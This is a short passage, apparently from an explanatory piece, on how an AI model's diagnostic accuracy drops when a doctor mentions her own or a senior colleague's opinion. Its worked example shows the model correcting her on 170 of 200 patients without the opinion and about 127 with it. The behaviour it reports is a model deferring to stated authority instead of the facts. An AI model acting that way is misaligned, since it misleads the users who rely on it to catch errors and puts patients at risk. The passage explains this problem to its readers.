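This is dangerous for a doctor who wants the model to catch her mistakes. Suppose she is wrong about 200 patients and the model, given only the facts, would be right about 85% of them, so it could correct her on 170. If she mentions that a senior colleague shares her view, and this reduces the model's accuracy as much as the appeal to authority did, it could correct her on only about 127. She can avoid some of this by describing the patient without giving her own or anyone else's opinion of the diagnosis.
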